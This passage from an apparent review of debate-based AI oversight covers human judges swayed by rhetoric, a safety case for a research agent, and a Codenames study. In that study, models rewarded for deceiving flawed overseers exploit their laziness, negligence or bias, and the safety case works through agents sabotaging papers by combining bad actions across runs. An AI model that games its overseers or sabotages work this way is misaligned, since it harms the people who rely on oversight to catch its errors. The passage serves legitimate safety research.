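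Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what this kind of training can teach. But their main models had only one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and even the largest had eight billion, which is very small by current standards. The models couldn't do the basic task reliably, so the experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments. It shows that a proof about ideal debaters doesn't guarantee that real ones will learn to play well. A trial with human participants is still on UK AISI's list of open problems.

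In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how people judge a simpler kind of debate when one side uses misleading rhetoric. Language models argued over which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or dwell on an early piece of information, and left the other side's speeches unchanged. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit.

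The rewriting moved judgements towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was significant by itself. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. The unaltered side also had no chance to respond to the new wording, as it would in a live debate.

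Only 30% of judges could say which side had used a misleading style. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time. Recognising the technique may have protected them, but Liu and colleagues asked about it after the verdict, so judges may instead have been criticising the side they had already rejected.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This large gap may not be due to speaking order, because there were only four stories and the order was the same in every version of a story. The two stories in which that side spoke first may just have been easier.

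Overall, judges were right only about half the time, and no protocol could tolerate an ε of about one half. But these people judged whole debates, while judges in the ε-fraction model answer only small questions. Researchers would need to measure errors on the small questions to know whether the model's assumption is realistic.

### Human error in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back a research paper after perhaps 12 hours, and then the company resets everything. The safety case makes four main claims:

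1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. Playing the game well means giving correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Human error threatens the second claim. Because people can't judge every debate, a model trained to imitate them does most of the judging. The company must therefore show that people's systematic errors are limited and that the model doesn't add many more. It could test people on questions with known answers, such as mathematics, but they might do worse on other subjects. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and say that nobody knows how low the error rate must be.

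For the fourth claim, they assume that every remaining error does as much harm as it can. Suppose 1% of actions are bad, the agent takes 200 actions per run, and it needs ten bad actions to sabotage a paper. A run would contain two bad actions on average, and if they occurred independently, fewer than one run in 10,000 would contain ten. But 100 runs would contain about 200 bad actions, enough to sabotage 20 papers if the agent could combine them across runs. The resets are meant to prevent this.

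Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Even a complete version would apply only where a few bad actions can't do great damage.

### Simulated overseers with known flaws

Researchers can use fewer resources to compare protocols if they simulate the overseers and choose their flaws. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* does this with a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A language model gives a one-word clue, and a fixed program guesses the words most similar to the clue. The score is the number of good words the program guesses before it guesses a bad one.

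The overseers are short programs that estimate this score. A lazy overseer skips two of the six good words, a negligent one skips two of the four bad words, and a biased one underestimates how similar two of the bad words are to the clue. The researchers tested three protocols. In the first, the overseer received only the clue. In consultancy, it also received a list of the words the model was aiming for. In critiques, it also received objections from a second model.

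They then repeated the training with an extra reward for clues that the flawed overseer rated more highly than a flawless one would. The table shows the true scores without and with this incentive to deceive:

| Overseer | Alone | Consultancy | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 3.29 → 3.29 | 3.11 → 3.11 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Lazy | 3.06 → 2.71 | 3.11 → 3.11 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
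| Biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 2.76 → 2.38 | 2.60 → 2.40 |

Consultancy removed the effect of laziness, and critiques also removed the effect of negligence. The researchers designed each protocol to take over the step that the overseer would have skipped. No protocol removed the effect of bias, because the overseer still had to compare words, and the bias was in that comparison.

The incentive showed how serious the flaws were. With it, the clues' true score fell from 2.78 to 1.73, but the average score given by the negligent overseer working alone fell only from 4.22 to 4.00, so the overseer would hardly have noticed the decline.

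Consultancy and critiques seem to reduce the damage from bias, but this may only mean that the model hadn't learned to exploit the bias fully. When the researchers replaced the model with a direct search for the most rewarding clues, true scores with a biased overseer fell to between 1.13 and 1.16 under all three protocols. A protocol tested against a weak opponent could therefore look safer than it is.

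### What measured human errors would add

Simulated overseers that skip exactly two words are unrealistic. Researchers could build more realistic simulations from a measured profile of human error. The profile would include miss and false alarm rates for each kind of question, what triggers the errors, how often different people make the same ones, and how well confidence predicts accuracy.

Such a profile would also reduce the share of errors whose location is unknown. Suppose people answer 1,000 questions and get 40 wrong, including 30 of the 100 questions about whether a program will run. The protocol could run those programs instead of asking people. People would then answer only the other 900 questions and get 10 wrong, so their error rate would fall from 4% to 1.1%. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get systematically wrong.

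An organisation could also use the profile to decide which raters to combine. Two raters who each make mistakes 15% of the time, but on different subjects, may be more useful together than two who make the same mistakes 10% of the time.

### How to choose ε

The main objection to the ε-fraction model is that someone has to choose ε, and nobody can count people's mistakes on questions whose answers are unknown.

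In the discussion of UK AISI's proposal, the reply to this objection offers two options. The first is to sample the questions and pay for much better answers, for example from teams of experts with plenty of time. If 300 independent expert answers all agreed with the ordinary judges' answers, the 3/n rule would put the rate of disagreement below about 1%. This works only if the sample resembles the questions that debaters will ask, and it can't reveal mistakes that the experts share with the judges. Researchers would also have to repeat it as training changes the questions.

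The second option is to raise ε until the protocol reports uncertainty too often to be useful, then lower it slightly. The reply acknowledges that this "isn't amazing". This method finds the highest rate of human error that the protocol can guard against while remaining useful, which may be lower than people's actual error rate. If the protocol becomes useless when ε reaches 3%, and expert answers suggest that people are wrong 5% of the time, the project needs better judges or an argument that depends less on any one answer.
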